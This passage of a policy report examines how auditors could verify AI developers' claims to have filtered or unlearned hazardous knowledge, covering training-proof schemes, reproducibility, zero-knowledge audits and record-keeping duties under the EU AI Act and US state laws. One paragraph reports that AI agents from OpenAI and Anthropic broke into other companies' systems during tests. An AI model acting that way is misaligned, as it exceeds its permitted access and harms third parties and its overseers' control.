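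If the developer committed to the unfiltered data, the filter version and the training corpus, the auditor can run the filter on the unfiltered data and check whether it produces the committed corpus. Small differences between machines complicate this check. A document that scored 0.0104999 on the developer's hardware might score 0.0105001 on the auditor's, and if the filter's threshold lies between those scores, that one document is enough to change the root. The auditor could then compare the hashes of individual documents and examine the few that differ, but only if the developer kept those hashes as well as the root.

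### Rerunning part of the training

To check whether the model was trained on the corpus, the auditor has to repeat some of the training. Routinely repeating all of it is unrealistic because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a government would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. But training consists of many small updates, so an auditor can rerun a few of them.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed an early version of this idea. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and logs which data went into each batch and which settings it used. A verifier picks a saved checkpoint, trains it on the recorded batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues measure the difference like this:

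error = (distance between the rerun and recorded checkpoints) ÷ (average distance that the two moved from the starting checkpoint)

If the weights moved about 10 units during the segment and the rerun ends 0.1 units from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 1%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a set tolerance.

Jia and colleagues had ownership disputes in mind. Someone who steals a finished model doesn't have the training log, and they argue that fabricating one by inverting the training process takes at least as much work as training. A developer making a false removal claim is in a stronger position, because it has the real log and a lot of computing power. Choi and colleagues therefore set a higher standard, that a proof should hold up against anyone with a feasible amount of computing power, not just someone trying to avoid the work of training.

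Their main addition ties the order of the training data to its content. The developer hashes every document, joins those hashes with a random number and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order in which the model sees the documents. If the developer drops a single document from the dataset, the seed changes, and so does the whole order. The developer therefore can't delete the hazardous documents from its records and leave the rest unchanged.

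An auditor can test the claimed order of the training data with little compute. Language models temporarily fit the text they were just trained on more closely, so a model's advantage on a group of training documents over unseen text tends to peak at the first checkpoint after training on them. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and in Pythia models of up to 1 billion. With a 1% sample of the data, their new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

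These tests can't reveal undeclared documents, because the auditor doesn't know what to test for, but rerunning a segment of the training can. When the researchers secretly added 5% extra data from GitHub to one segment of a GPT-2 run, the rerun's result visibly differed from the recorded checkpoint. They acknowledge that their defenses would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This is a serious gap for claims that hazardous documents were removed, because such documents are rare. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance, so it wouldn't cover the 100 million attempts in Beam's later training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that other researchers found some training-proof schemes, including the original proof-of-learning, could be forged.

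*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that logs every training update instead of relying on occasional checkpoints. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the update. It also incorporates the previous entry, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. The system reruns about 1% of the updates during training. For models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long in setups that split the work across processors. An auditor with the training data can also query the record to check that a given sample was not used, which is close to checking a claim that data was removed. The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program that signs the entries.

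In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system caught nearly all undeclared changes large enough to poison a model, but the researchers had spread those changes evenly over the run. If each update has a 1% chance of being rerun, the probability that none of k altered updates is rerun is 0.99^k, which is about 5% for 300 altered updates and about 90% for 10. An auditor can rerun a larger share afterwards only if the developer has kept the data and enough checkpoints.

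### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI training, split sums across thousands of parallel units and combine the parts in an order that varies with the hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these small differences can accumulate over a run and produce different weights, so even a correct rerun may not match the original exactly. The auditor therefore has to allow some error, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide a small change within it.

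*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarizes the guidance for PyTorch, a widely used training framework. With the right settings, developers can make a training run repeatable on one platform and software release, but the guidance doesn't guarantee an exact match on another type of GPU or another version of the framework. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the slowdown from exact repeatability at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight identical GPUs. That is tolerable, but an auditor in 2031 would need the same kind of processor and the old software. A developer that keeps its checkpoints should therefore also keep the software and a record of the hardware. *Hawkeye* offers auditors a way to reproduce a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor.

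In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the dependence on hardware. Their company, Gensyn, wrote a library that performs every sum in a fixed order, so it gives identical results on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. The team used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, and published the data, the code, a hash for each step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can rerun a step on a single consumer machine and check that the result matches bit for bit, and many volunteers together could cover the whole run. If every step from the initial weights to the final ones reproduces exactly with the published data, there is no margin of error in which undeclared data could be hidden.

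The method made training about five times slower than optimized PyTorch on the team's six-machine cluster, not counting the roughly six seconds that hashing added to each step. Partly for this reason, the model was trained on about a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it scores lower on benchmarks.

### Why the weights are not enough

An auditor can't avoid this work by comparing the released weights with those of a model that never saw the disputed data, because the comparison can't prove removal. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* gives a mathematical reason. Each training update is an average over a batch of examples, and averages over large batches vary little. If σ² is the variance of updates from single examples, the probability that the update from a batch of b examples differs from the expected one by more than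 ε is at most σ²/(bε²). When σ²/ε² is 100, the bound is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. Two large batches with no documents in common can therefore change the weights in almost the same way.

A developer could claim to have unlearned a document without changing the model, and no inspection of the weights would disprove the claim. A log of checkpoints also doesn't settle whether the claim is true if someone can find a different dataset that fits the log.

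Researchers dispute how easily a developer could exploit this. *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* argues from experiments on several kinds of hardware that existing methods of substituting data are unrealistic and easy to detect. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, also call for reassessing how strong these methods are. Even if both papers are right, a log that a developer assembles after a dispute begins is weaker evidence than one whose hashes it deposited during training. A developer that has committed to the data and its order in advance can't search afterwards for a more convenient dataset, and Choi and colleagues say that this defense rules out the forged logs known in 2023.

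### Proofs of unlearning in trusted hardware

Early work on certifying unlearning assumed that the auditor could retrain the model. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2021) describes an audit that retrains the model on the remaining data and compares the result with the unlearned model. Linear models are small enough for this, unlike large language models.

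*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) instead uses trusted hardware, Intel's SGX, a processor feature that runs code in a protected area of memory called an enclave. The processor signs a statement of which code it ran. The developer splits its data into separate parts and trains a submodel on each, so deleting a record requires retraining only the submodels that learned from it. The enclave first certifies that the original model learned from the record, and later that the new model came from correct retraining without it. The design also covers the predictions users later receive, since a dishonest developer could unlearn the record in one copy of the model and keep serving another.

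This is far from a frontier language model. Enclaves like those Weng and colleagues used gave applications about 94 megabytes of memory, or 188 in a later version, and Beam's weights alone take up over 5,000 times as much. Weng and colleagues get around this limit by storing data and submodels outside the enclave and checking their integrity when loading them back. Their scheme also certifies retraining, but most methods for removing hazardous knowledge adjust the existing weights instead. Anyone who relies on the signature also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

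### Zero-knowledge audits

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a stated result without revealing the private data it used. It relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chipmaker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that dataset. Auditors can later request the result of a computation on the hidden data, with a proof that the result is correct. In principle, a regulator could have a new hazard classifier run on the corpus without seeing the corpus. The developer would still have to keep the corpus, because it can't prove anything new about data it has deleted.

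Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects figures reported by developers of these systems. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step of fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-center GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. These figures are for a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. For full training runs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that existing techniques would multiply the cost by about 500,000.

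*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by testing the finished model instead of proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts those texts. For the parts of the computation that the prototype covers, a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Verifying it takes less than half a second.

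Such a proof doesn't show what data the developer used, but the method can compare a model with an earlier committed version. This would help an auditor check claims that a model has unlearned something. A developer could commit to the checkpoint from before the removal and to the released model, then prove how much worse the released model predicts hazardous text, without giving anyone the more dangerous checkpoint. The auditor would still need to know that the earlier checkpoint was the real one and that the text was a fair test.

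Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed a system for auditing full pretraining runs, with a 405-billion-parameter model as their example. The developer would commit to intermediate results during training, and auditors would demand proofs for randomly chosen steps. Because a developer could otherwise invent consistent records of a computation that never happened, the system includes a device that records traffic between the machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader measure, hashing all information that enters or leaves a data center. Such records would help show that a developer hadn't left data out of its account.

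Their design could also enforce a limit on the share of training documents that a public classifier flags, but the limit would be too loose for most removal claims. The proof relies on a sample and on Hoeffding's inequality, a general statistical bound. Even if a sample of 100,000 documents contains no flagged ones, the bound can't rule out a flagged share of up to about 0.4% at 95% confidence. A corpus of 10 billion documents could therefore still contain up to 39 million hazardous ones. The 3/n rule, which applies when a sample contains no flagged documents, would lower that figure to 300,000.

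Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a proof of concept is about three years away, but the plan depends on 13 unsolved problems. The largest training run that outsiders can now check step by step, Open-1B, took about 4 × 10^21 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is some 2,600 times fewer than the 10^25 above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The proposed system also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, so it couldn't verify the removal that Jin and colleagues carried out.

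## What does the EU AI Act require developers to keep?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires AI developers to document how they built a model and to keep most of that documentation for ten years. But on the most natural reading of the act, a developer that claims to have removed hazardous knowledge from a large language model doesn't have to keep the training corpus, the filter version or the checkpoint from before the removal.

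The act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. High-risk systems serve sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, or form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. General-purpose models, which include large language models, can perform many different tasks. Developers have extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations.

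The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the act in 2026, did not change that date but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which will now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

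### The provisions

For high-risk systems, *Article 18* of the EU AI Act sets the main retention period, and *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain. *Annex XI* gives the equivalent list for general-purpose models. Developers of these models can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Two of its three chapters cover such records: the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) and the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

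| Provision | What it covers | Period | Description or artefact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV (high-risk systems) | Technical documentation, including datasheets on the training data, data-cleaning methods and test logs | The provider must write it before the system goes on the market | Description, apart from the test logs |
| Article 18 (high-risk systems) | The technical documentation, quality-management documents, certifiers' decisions and the declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market | Description |
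| Article 19 (high-risk systems) | Logs that the system generates automatically in use | As long as the system's purpose requires, and at least 6 months | Artefact |
| Article 74 (high-risk systems) | Authorities' access to training, validation and testing datasets | None | Access to an artefact, with no duty to keep it |
| Article 53 and Annex XI (general-purpose models) | Technical documentation, including the origin of the data and "curation methodologies" | The developer must keep it up to date; no end date | Description |
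| Article 54 (general-purpose models) | A copy of that documentation, held by a non-EU developer's representative | 10 years after the model goes on the market | Description |
| Transparency Measure 1.1 | Model documentation, including earlier versions | 10 years after the model goes on the market | Description |
| Transparency Measure 1.3 | Documented information, "retained as evidence of compliance" | None stated | Description |
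| Safety Measure 3.5 | Outside evaluators' access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations | None | Access to an artefact, with no duty to keep it |
| Safety Measure 5.1 | Safety mitigations, with data filtering as an example | None | Neither |
| Safety Measure 9.4 | Documentation of information about serious incidents | At least 5 years | Mostly description |
| Safety Measure 10.1 | Detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety mitigations | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | Description |
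| Safety Commitment 6 | Security for the model's weights | Until the developer publishes or securely deletes them | Protects an artefact while it exists |

### High-risk systems

The rules for high-risk systems show that the EU's legislators could require developers to keep an artefact when they wanted to. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate, as far as the logs are under their control. Annex IV requires test logs, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. But for training data it requires only datasheets that describe the datasets, their origin and how the provider cleaned them. Article 18's ten-year retention duty covers only documents.

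The act sets one retention period for documents and another for logs, but none for datasets. Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the datasets behind a high-risk system, but it is hard to infer a retention period from a right of access. A lawyer could still argue that a provider that has deleted a dataset has broken the law because it can't give full access to it. Suppose a company starts selling a hiring tool in 2028 and deletes the training data in 2029. In 2031 an authority could still demand the datasheet, which the company must keep until 2038, but would have no dataset to compare it with.

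Article 18 also requires each EU country to set conditions for keeping the documentation available if a provider based there goes bankrupt or closes before the ten years are up. The code of practice has no similar provision for general-purpose models.

### General-purpose models

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must cover the type and provenance of the data, "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", the number of data points, and any measures for detecting unsuitable sources. The developer must also publish a shorter summary of the training content.

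The annex requires this information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which leaves the level of detail open. A developer might write only that it used a classifier to remove documents about biological weapons, or it might also give the classifier's version, its threshold and the number of documents removed. The AI Office could reasonably insist on the fuller account for a powerful model, although that would still be only a description of the filtering.

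Annex XI doesn't mention unlearning, but for models with systemic risk it requires a description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", which is broad enough to include unlearning.

Article 53 sets no retention period. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. For a developer based in the EU, such as the French company Mistral AI, the ten-year period comes only from the code of practice.

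The Transparency Chapter also notes that developers of models released under a free and open-source license don't have to follow its documentation measures unless the model poses systemic risk. Removal claims matter most for open models, because their users can train refusals away. Yet if an open model is below the systemic-risk threshold, its developer may not have to write any technical documentation, let alone keep the filter.

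### The code of practice

Measure 1.1 of the Transparency Chapter requires developers to keep old versions of their documentation as well as the current one, so a developer can't quietly replace its account of a filter. If its 2026 documentation describes a word list and its 2029 documentation describes a classifier, a regulator can see both and ask why they differ, but can't tell from the documents which account is true.

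Measure 5.1 of the Safety and Security Chapter lists filtering training data as an example of a safety mitigation. It refers to data that might give a model bad tendencies, such as writing out reasoning that misrepresents how it reached an answer. The list doesn't mention hazardous knowledge or unlearning, but it is open-ended. The mitigations a developer chooses must withstand attempts to defeat them, including by further training.

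Before releasing a model, a developer following the chapter has good reasons to keep its artefacts. It has to test whether its mitigations work as planned, and it sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report describes every safety mitigation and its limitations. It also compares the model's risks with mitigations in place to those of a "fully elicited" model, which testers have pushed to show its full capabilities. The developer must give evaluation teams access to the version with the fewest mitigations and, where appropriate, relevant training data. If the developer relies on unlearning, much of this would be easier with the checkpoint from before the removal.

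After release, the ten-year duty in Measure 10.1 covers "a detailed description of the safety mitigations implemented". The developer must also keep track of its key decisions about risk, though it may store this information in different places across the company and compile it only when the AI Office asks. The Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for many more. These samples show how the model behaved in tests, but not what the developer removed from its training data.

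Measure 3.5 comes closest to giving outsiders continuing access to a pre-removal checkpoint. It requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists". A helpful-only version suits the evaluation of a model that has learned to refuse. It would be less useful for a model that has undergone unlearning, because a helpful-only version made from the unlearned weights would also lack the removed knowledge. Evaluators would need the pre-removal checkpoint, but if the developer has deleted it, they get only the remaining version with the fewest mitigations. If the developer filtered the data from the start, the equivalent is a second model trained on the unfiltered data, which most developers never train.

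The chapter's security rules even give developers a reason to delete old checkpoints. Under Commitment 6, a developer must protect a model until it publishes the weights or has "securely deleted" them. The protections for unreleased weights include encryption, restricted access and a register of every device and location that holds a copy. A pre-removal checkpoint is a more dangerous version of the model, and the developer no longer sells that version, so deleting it saves the cost of protecting it. If the developer kept the register's old entries, which the chapter doesn't require, they could later help show that the checkpoint had existed.

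Measure 9.4 sets a five-year retention period for documentation of serious incidents, counted from the date of the incident or of the documentation, whichever is later. This documentation includes an analysis of the root cause and of any mitigations that failed. If someone used a supposedly filtered model to make a weapon, the duty would cover what the developer learned in its investigation, but it would not preserve a corpus that the developer had already deleted.

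### The case for a wider duty

The Commission's lawyers could argue that these texts together require more than descriptions. Measure 1.3 of the Transparency Chapter requires developers to retain documented information "as evidence of compliance". The Safety and Security Chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible. Article 91 of the act allows the Commission to request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The best evidence that a developer filtered its data is the filter and the data, so a developer that deletes them cannot prove its claim or answer the Commission's questions. The Safety and Security Chapter partly supports this reading, since it says that readers should interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

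Measure 1.3 is the weakest part of the argument. It requires developers to check the quality of the "documented information", meaning the model documentation that Measure 1.1 requires, and to protect it from "unintended alterations". It doesn't mention the datasets or models that the documentation describes, and it doesn't require hash commitments.

The reproducibility requirement is more promising. The chapter defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent evaluation results with the same input data, code and conditions. The input data is the test material, not the training corpus. But repeating a test requires the model that was tested, so if a developer reports how much unlearning lowered a score, repeating the comparison requires the checkpoints from before and after unlearning. However, the definition sets no retention period and allows several kinds of proof, including a successful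 reproduction by an independent third party. A developer could have an outside laboratory repeat the comparison before release and then delete the earlier checkpoint.

The European Commission's text of *Article 91*, consolidated in July 2026, gives the widest power of the three. "Information" could well include a filter's code, since the Commission's own procedural rules refer to "source code or any other information". However, the article gives the Commission access to information without requiring developers to keep it. It refers to fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but a developer that says it deleted the corpus in 2027 may be giving a correct and complete answer.

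A developer that can't support its claims still risks the Commission doubting that its mitigations were adequate, ordering an evaluation or demanding further safeguards. This gives a cautious developer a reason to keep its artefacts, but it is not a duty to keep specified items for a specified period. The Commission had not announced formal proceedings against a model developer by early December 2026, so no decision has tested either reading.

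### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can test a model if the developer's documents leave doubts about a removal claim. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the EU countries. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

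*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, sets out what that access can involve. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, and for the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. It can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't see which tests the evaluators are running.

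With the weights, evaluators could test how quickly further training restored the missing knowledge, but they would still need a model for comparison. The regulation's list doesn't mention training data or earlier checkpoints, but the Commission could ask for them because the list isn't exhaustive and the regulation requires access to all the "elements" of the model needed for the evaluation.

A developer might object that Article 92 doesn't cover an old checkpoint. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Annex XI quotes, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A pre-removal checkpoint that the developer never released arguably fits that exclusion, as does a twin trained on unfiltered data. The Commission could reply that the checkpoint is an earlier stage of a model that did go on the market, and that evaluators can demand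 the same access as employees who can load it. The second argument is stronger, but it works only while the developer still has the checkpoint.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It applies to breaking the main rules, refusing access, and giving false or incomplete answers, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the EU market, but it may not have enough staff to use these powers often. Christoph describes the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the organization Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

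### Deadlines for fines, and orders to preserve

Regulation 2026/1755 gives the Commission five years from the day of an offense to impose a fine. If the offense continues, the five years start on the day it ends. Each step in an investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the Commission must impose any fine within ten years in total. Time that a case spends before the EU's Court of Justice doesn't count.

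Suppose a developer releases a model on September 1, 2026 and gives the AI Office a misleading description of its filter the same day. The Commission has until September 2031 to impose a fine. If it sends a request for information in August 2031, the deadline moves to August 2036, and the absolute limit is September 2036. In this example, the ten-year duty to keep the documentation also ends in September 2036.

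The retention period and the time limit for fines don't match if the offense continues. If the same developer fails to correct inadequate documentation until it withdraws the model in September 2030, the Commission has until 2035 to impose a fine, or until 2040 with interruptions. The developer could discard its documentation in 2036, four years before that final deadline. The corpus, the filter and the earlier checkpoint have no minimum retention period, so the developer could discard them in the first year. The regulation also allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if the developer's information turns out to have been misleading, but few records may remain by then.

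A preservation order would close part of this gap, but no article of the regulation expressly provides for one. Article 5(3) allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, "including" keeping a model off the market. The word "including" leaves room for other measures, which might include an order to keep a checkpoint. The Commission can take interim measures only if there is initial evidence of an infringement and the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. The risk that a developer will delete evidence is not a listed ground, so the Commission would have to show that losing a checkpoint could itself contribute to serious harm.

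The Act can also lead developers to keep records in two less direct ways. First, Article 91 requires a developer to supply "the information requested", and a developer that deletes a file after receiving a request for it can hardly claim to have done so. A precise request therefore works somewhat like a preservation order for the items it lists. Second, a developer can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, which the Commission can then make binding, as Christoph explains. These could include a promise to keep a pre-removal checkpoint. The Commission has ordered online platforms to retain documents under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

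### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

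*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions as mainly about how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The EU also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal inquiries.

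In these accounts, the Commission asked for explanations and overdue documents, and none of them mentions a request for a corpus, a filter or a checkpoint. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, calls the requests a preliminary step before any formal investigation. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company can be fined if it ignores that one too.

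The Commission did not name the recipients. Cornelißen notes that most had no informal contact with the AI Office, so the largest developers may not have been among them. OpenAI and Anthropic received questions later, after their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. In November the Commission asked them for more detail, including the number of incidents and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was assessing the answers and could open formal investigations that month. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents.

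In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society, two other organizations, members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote that the act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example those about computing power and evaluation results.

### Older models and developers outside the code

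For models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises developers to work out which of their models qualify for this transition period.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, developers of these older models don't have to retrain them, or make them unlearn data, to meet the copyright rules if information about the training data is no longer available or would be disproportionately hard to recover. They must disclose and justify the gap in their copyright policy and in the public summary of training content. This is sensible for developers that had no earlier duty to keep records, but it means the missing information won't be recovered.

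Such gaps can also affect newer models that reuse older filters. OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, three days after the cutoff, but the model reused the filters for weapons-related material from GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. If OpenAI no longer had the exact version of those filters, the gap would affect claims about both models, even though only GPT-4o qualifies for the transition period.

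The code's retention periods bind only the companies that have signed it. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and names Meta as the most prominent developer that had not signed by May 2026. Meta still has to produce the documentation the act requires for Muse Spark, but it hasn't promised to keep old versions of that documentation for ten years, or to give outside evaluators the version of the model with the fewest mitigations. According to the Commission's guidelines, developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

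## What do laws and bills outside the EU require?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for the largest AI developers, and these laws require developers to keep less than the EU does. Developers must publish safety documents, and if they redact part of one, they must keep the full text for five years. The closest US rule to a duty to keep training data is in a California regulation on hiring.

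The retention duty takes up half a sentence in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law. Nearly the same words appear in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027.

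The table also covers two other California rules and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which the final version replaced.

| Law | What must the developer or employer keep? | Period | Description or artefact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The full text of any published safety document that it redacts | 5 years | Description |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | The same | 5 years | Description |
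| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | The full safety protocol with all revisions, and test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | As long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years | Description, though the test records might include test materials |
| Illinois SB 315 | The full text of any published safety document that it redacts | 5 years | Description |
| Illinois SB 315 | The outside auditor's full report | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | Description |
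| California AB 2013 | Nothing, but it must publish a description of the training data | None | Description |
| California employment rules | Data that a hiring system uses or produces, and data used to build or adapt it for a particular employer | 4 years | Artefact |

### Redacted documents

Suppose a developer reports that it removed every document scoring above 0.0105 on a classifier for biological weapons, and redacts the number as a trade secret. It must keep an unredacted copy for five years. A developer that writes only that it filtered its data has nothing to redact, so the duty doesn't require it to keep anything. The duty therefore preserves the most information about developers that were already willing to write detailed reports.

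None of the three laws requires a developer to describe a data filter. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they reduce catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also summarize their risk assessments for each new model. A developer could claim in either document that it removed related material from its training data, but it could also rely on refusals and monitoring and not mention the data.

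New York's final act doesn't give the state a specific right to see the text that a developer has redacted and kept, so state officials would have to use their general powers of investigation. The New York and Illinois laws list the violations that can lead to a fine, such as failing to publish a required document or to report an incident. Neither list includes failing to retain the unredacted text.

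Both laws, including California's, prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A false claim to have removed weapons knowledge would probably qualify, but to prove the claim false, a state would need the kind of evidence that none of these laws requires a developer to keep. The laws also excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest developer therefore has some reason to keep its filter and logs, since it could use them to show that its statement met this standard.

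A developer could also create a stronger duty for itself in its framework. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to comply with its own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. If the developer promised in its framework to keep every pre-removal checkpoint for ten years, deleting one early would be a violation. But the developer could change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

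### The test records that New York dropped

The June 2025 version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had a broader retention duty. A large developer would have had to keep its full safety protocol, with the date of every revision, whether or not it redacted anything. It would also have had to record the specific tests it used to assess a model, and their results, in enough detail for third parties "to replicate the testing procedure".

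For a removal claim, such a record might include the questions, the prompts, the settings and the scoring method. If a developer reported how far unlearning had lowered a model's score, an investigator could use this record to give the released model the same test and check the score after removal. Checking the earlier score would take the pre-removal checkpoint, which the bill didn't require developers to keep. The investigator could still use the test records to rule out that the developer had made the test harder or changed the scoring after the removal.

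New York's final law does not include this duty. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless California's law replaced its text. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised on a version that adopted much of the California law, which has no equivalent duty to keep test records. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

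The retention period also became shorter. Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2027 and withdraws it in March 2031. The June 2025 text would have required it to keep its protocol and test records until March 2036. The final act requires it to keep redacted text for five years but doesn't specify when that period begins. If it begins on publication, the duty ends in March 2032, a year after the withdrawal. If the model stays in use for more than five years, the duty could end before the developer withdraws it.

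Two other changes weakened the duty to keep records. The June 2025 text had allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of any transparency requirement, including retention, and up to $30 million for later ones. It had also given the attorney general access to the safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them.

New York could restore some of this by regulation. The final act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to implement the law and consider additional "reporting or publication requirements". The office could plausibly require developers to report how they tested a removal claim. A rule requiring them to keep a corpus or a checkpoint would be harder to justify, since the act itself requires neither.

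### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's main requirements. These include following the developer's own framework and not making false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably examine a removal claim.

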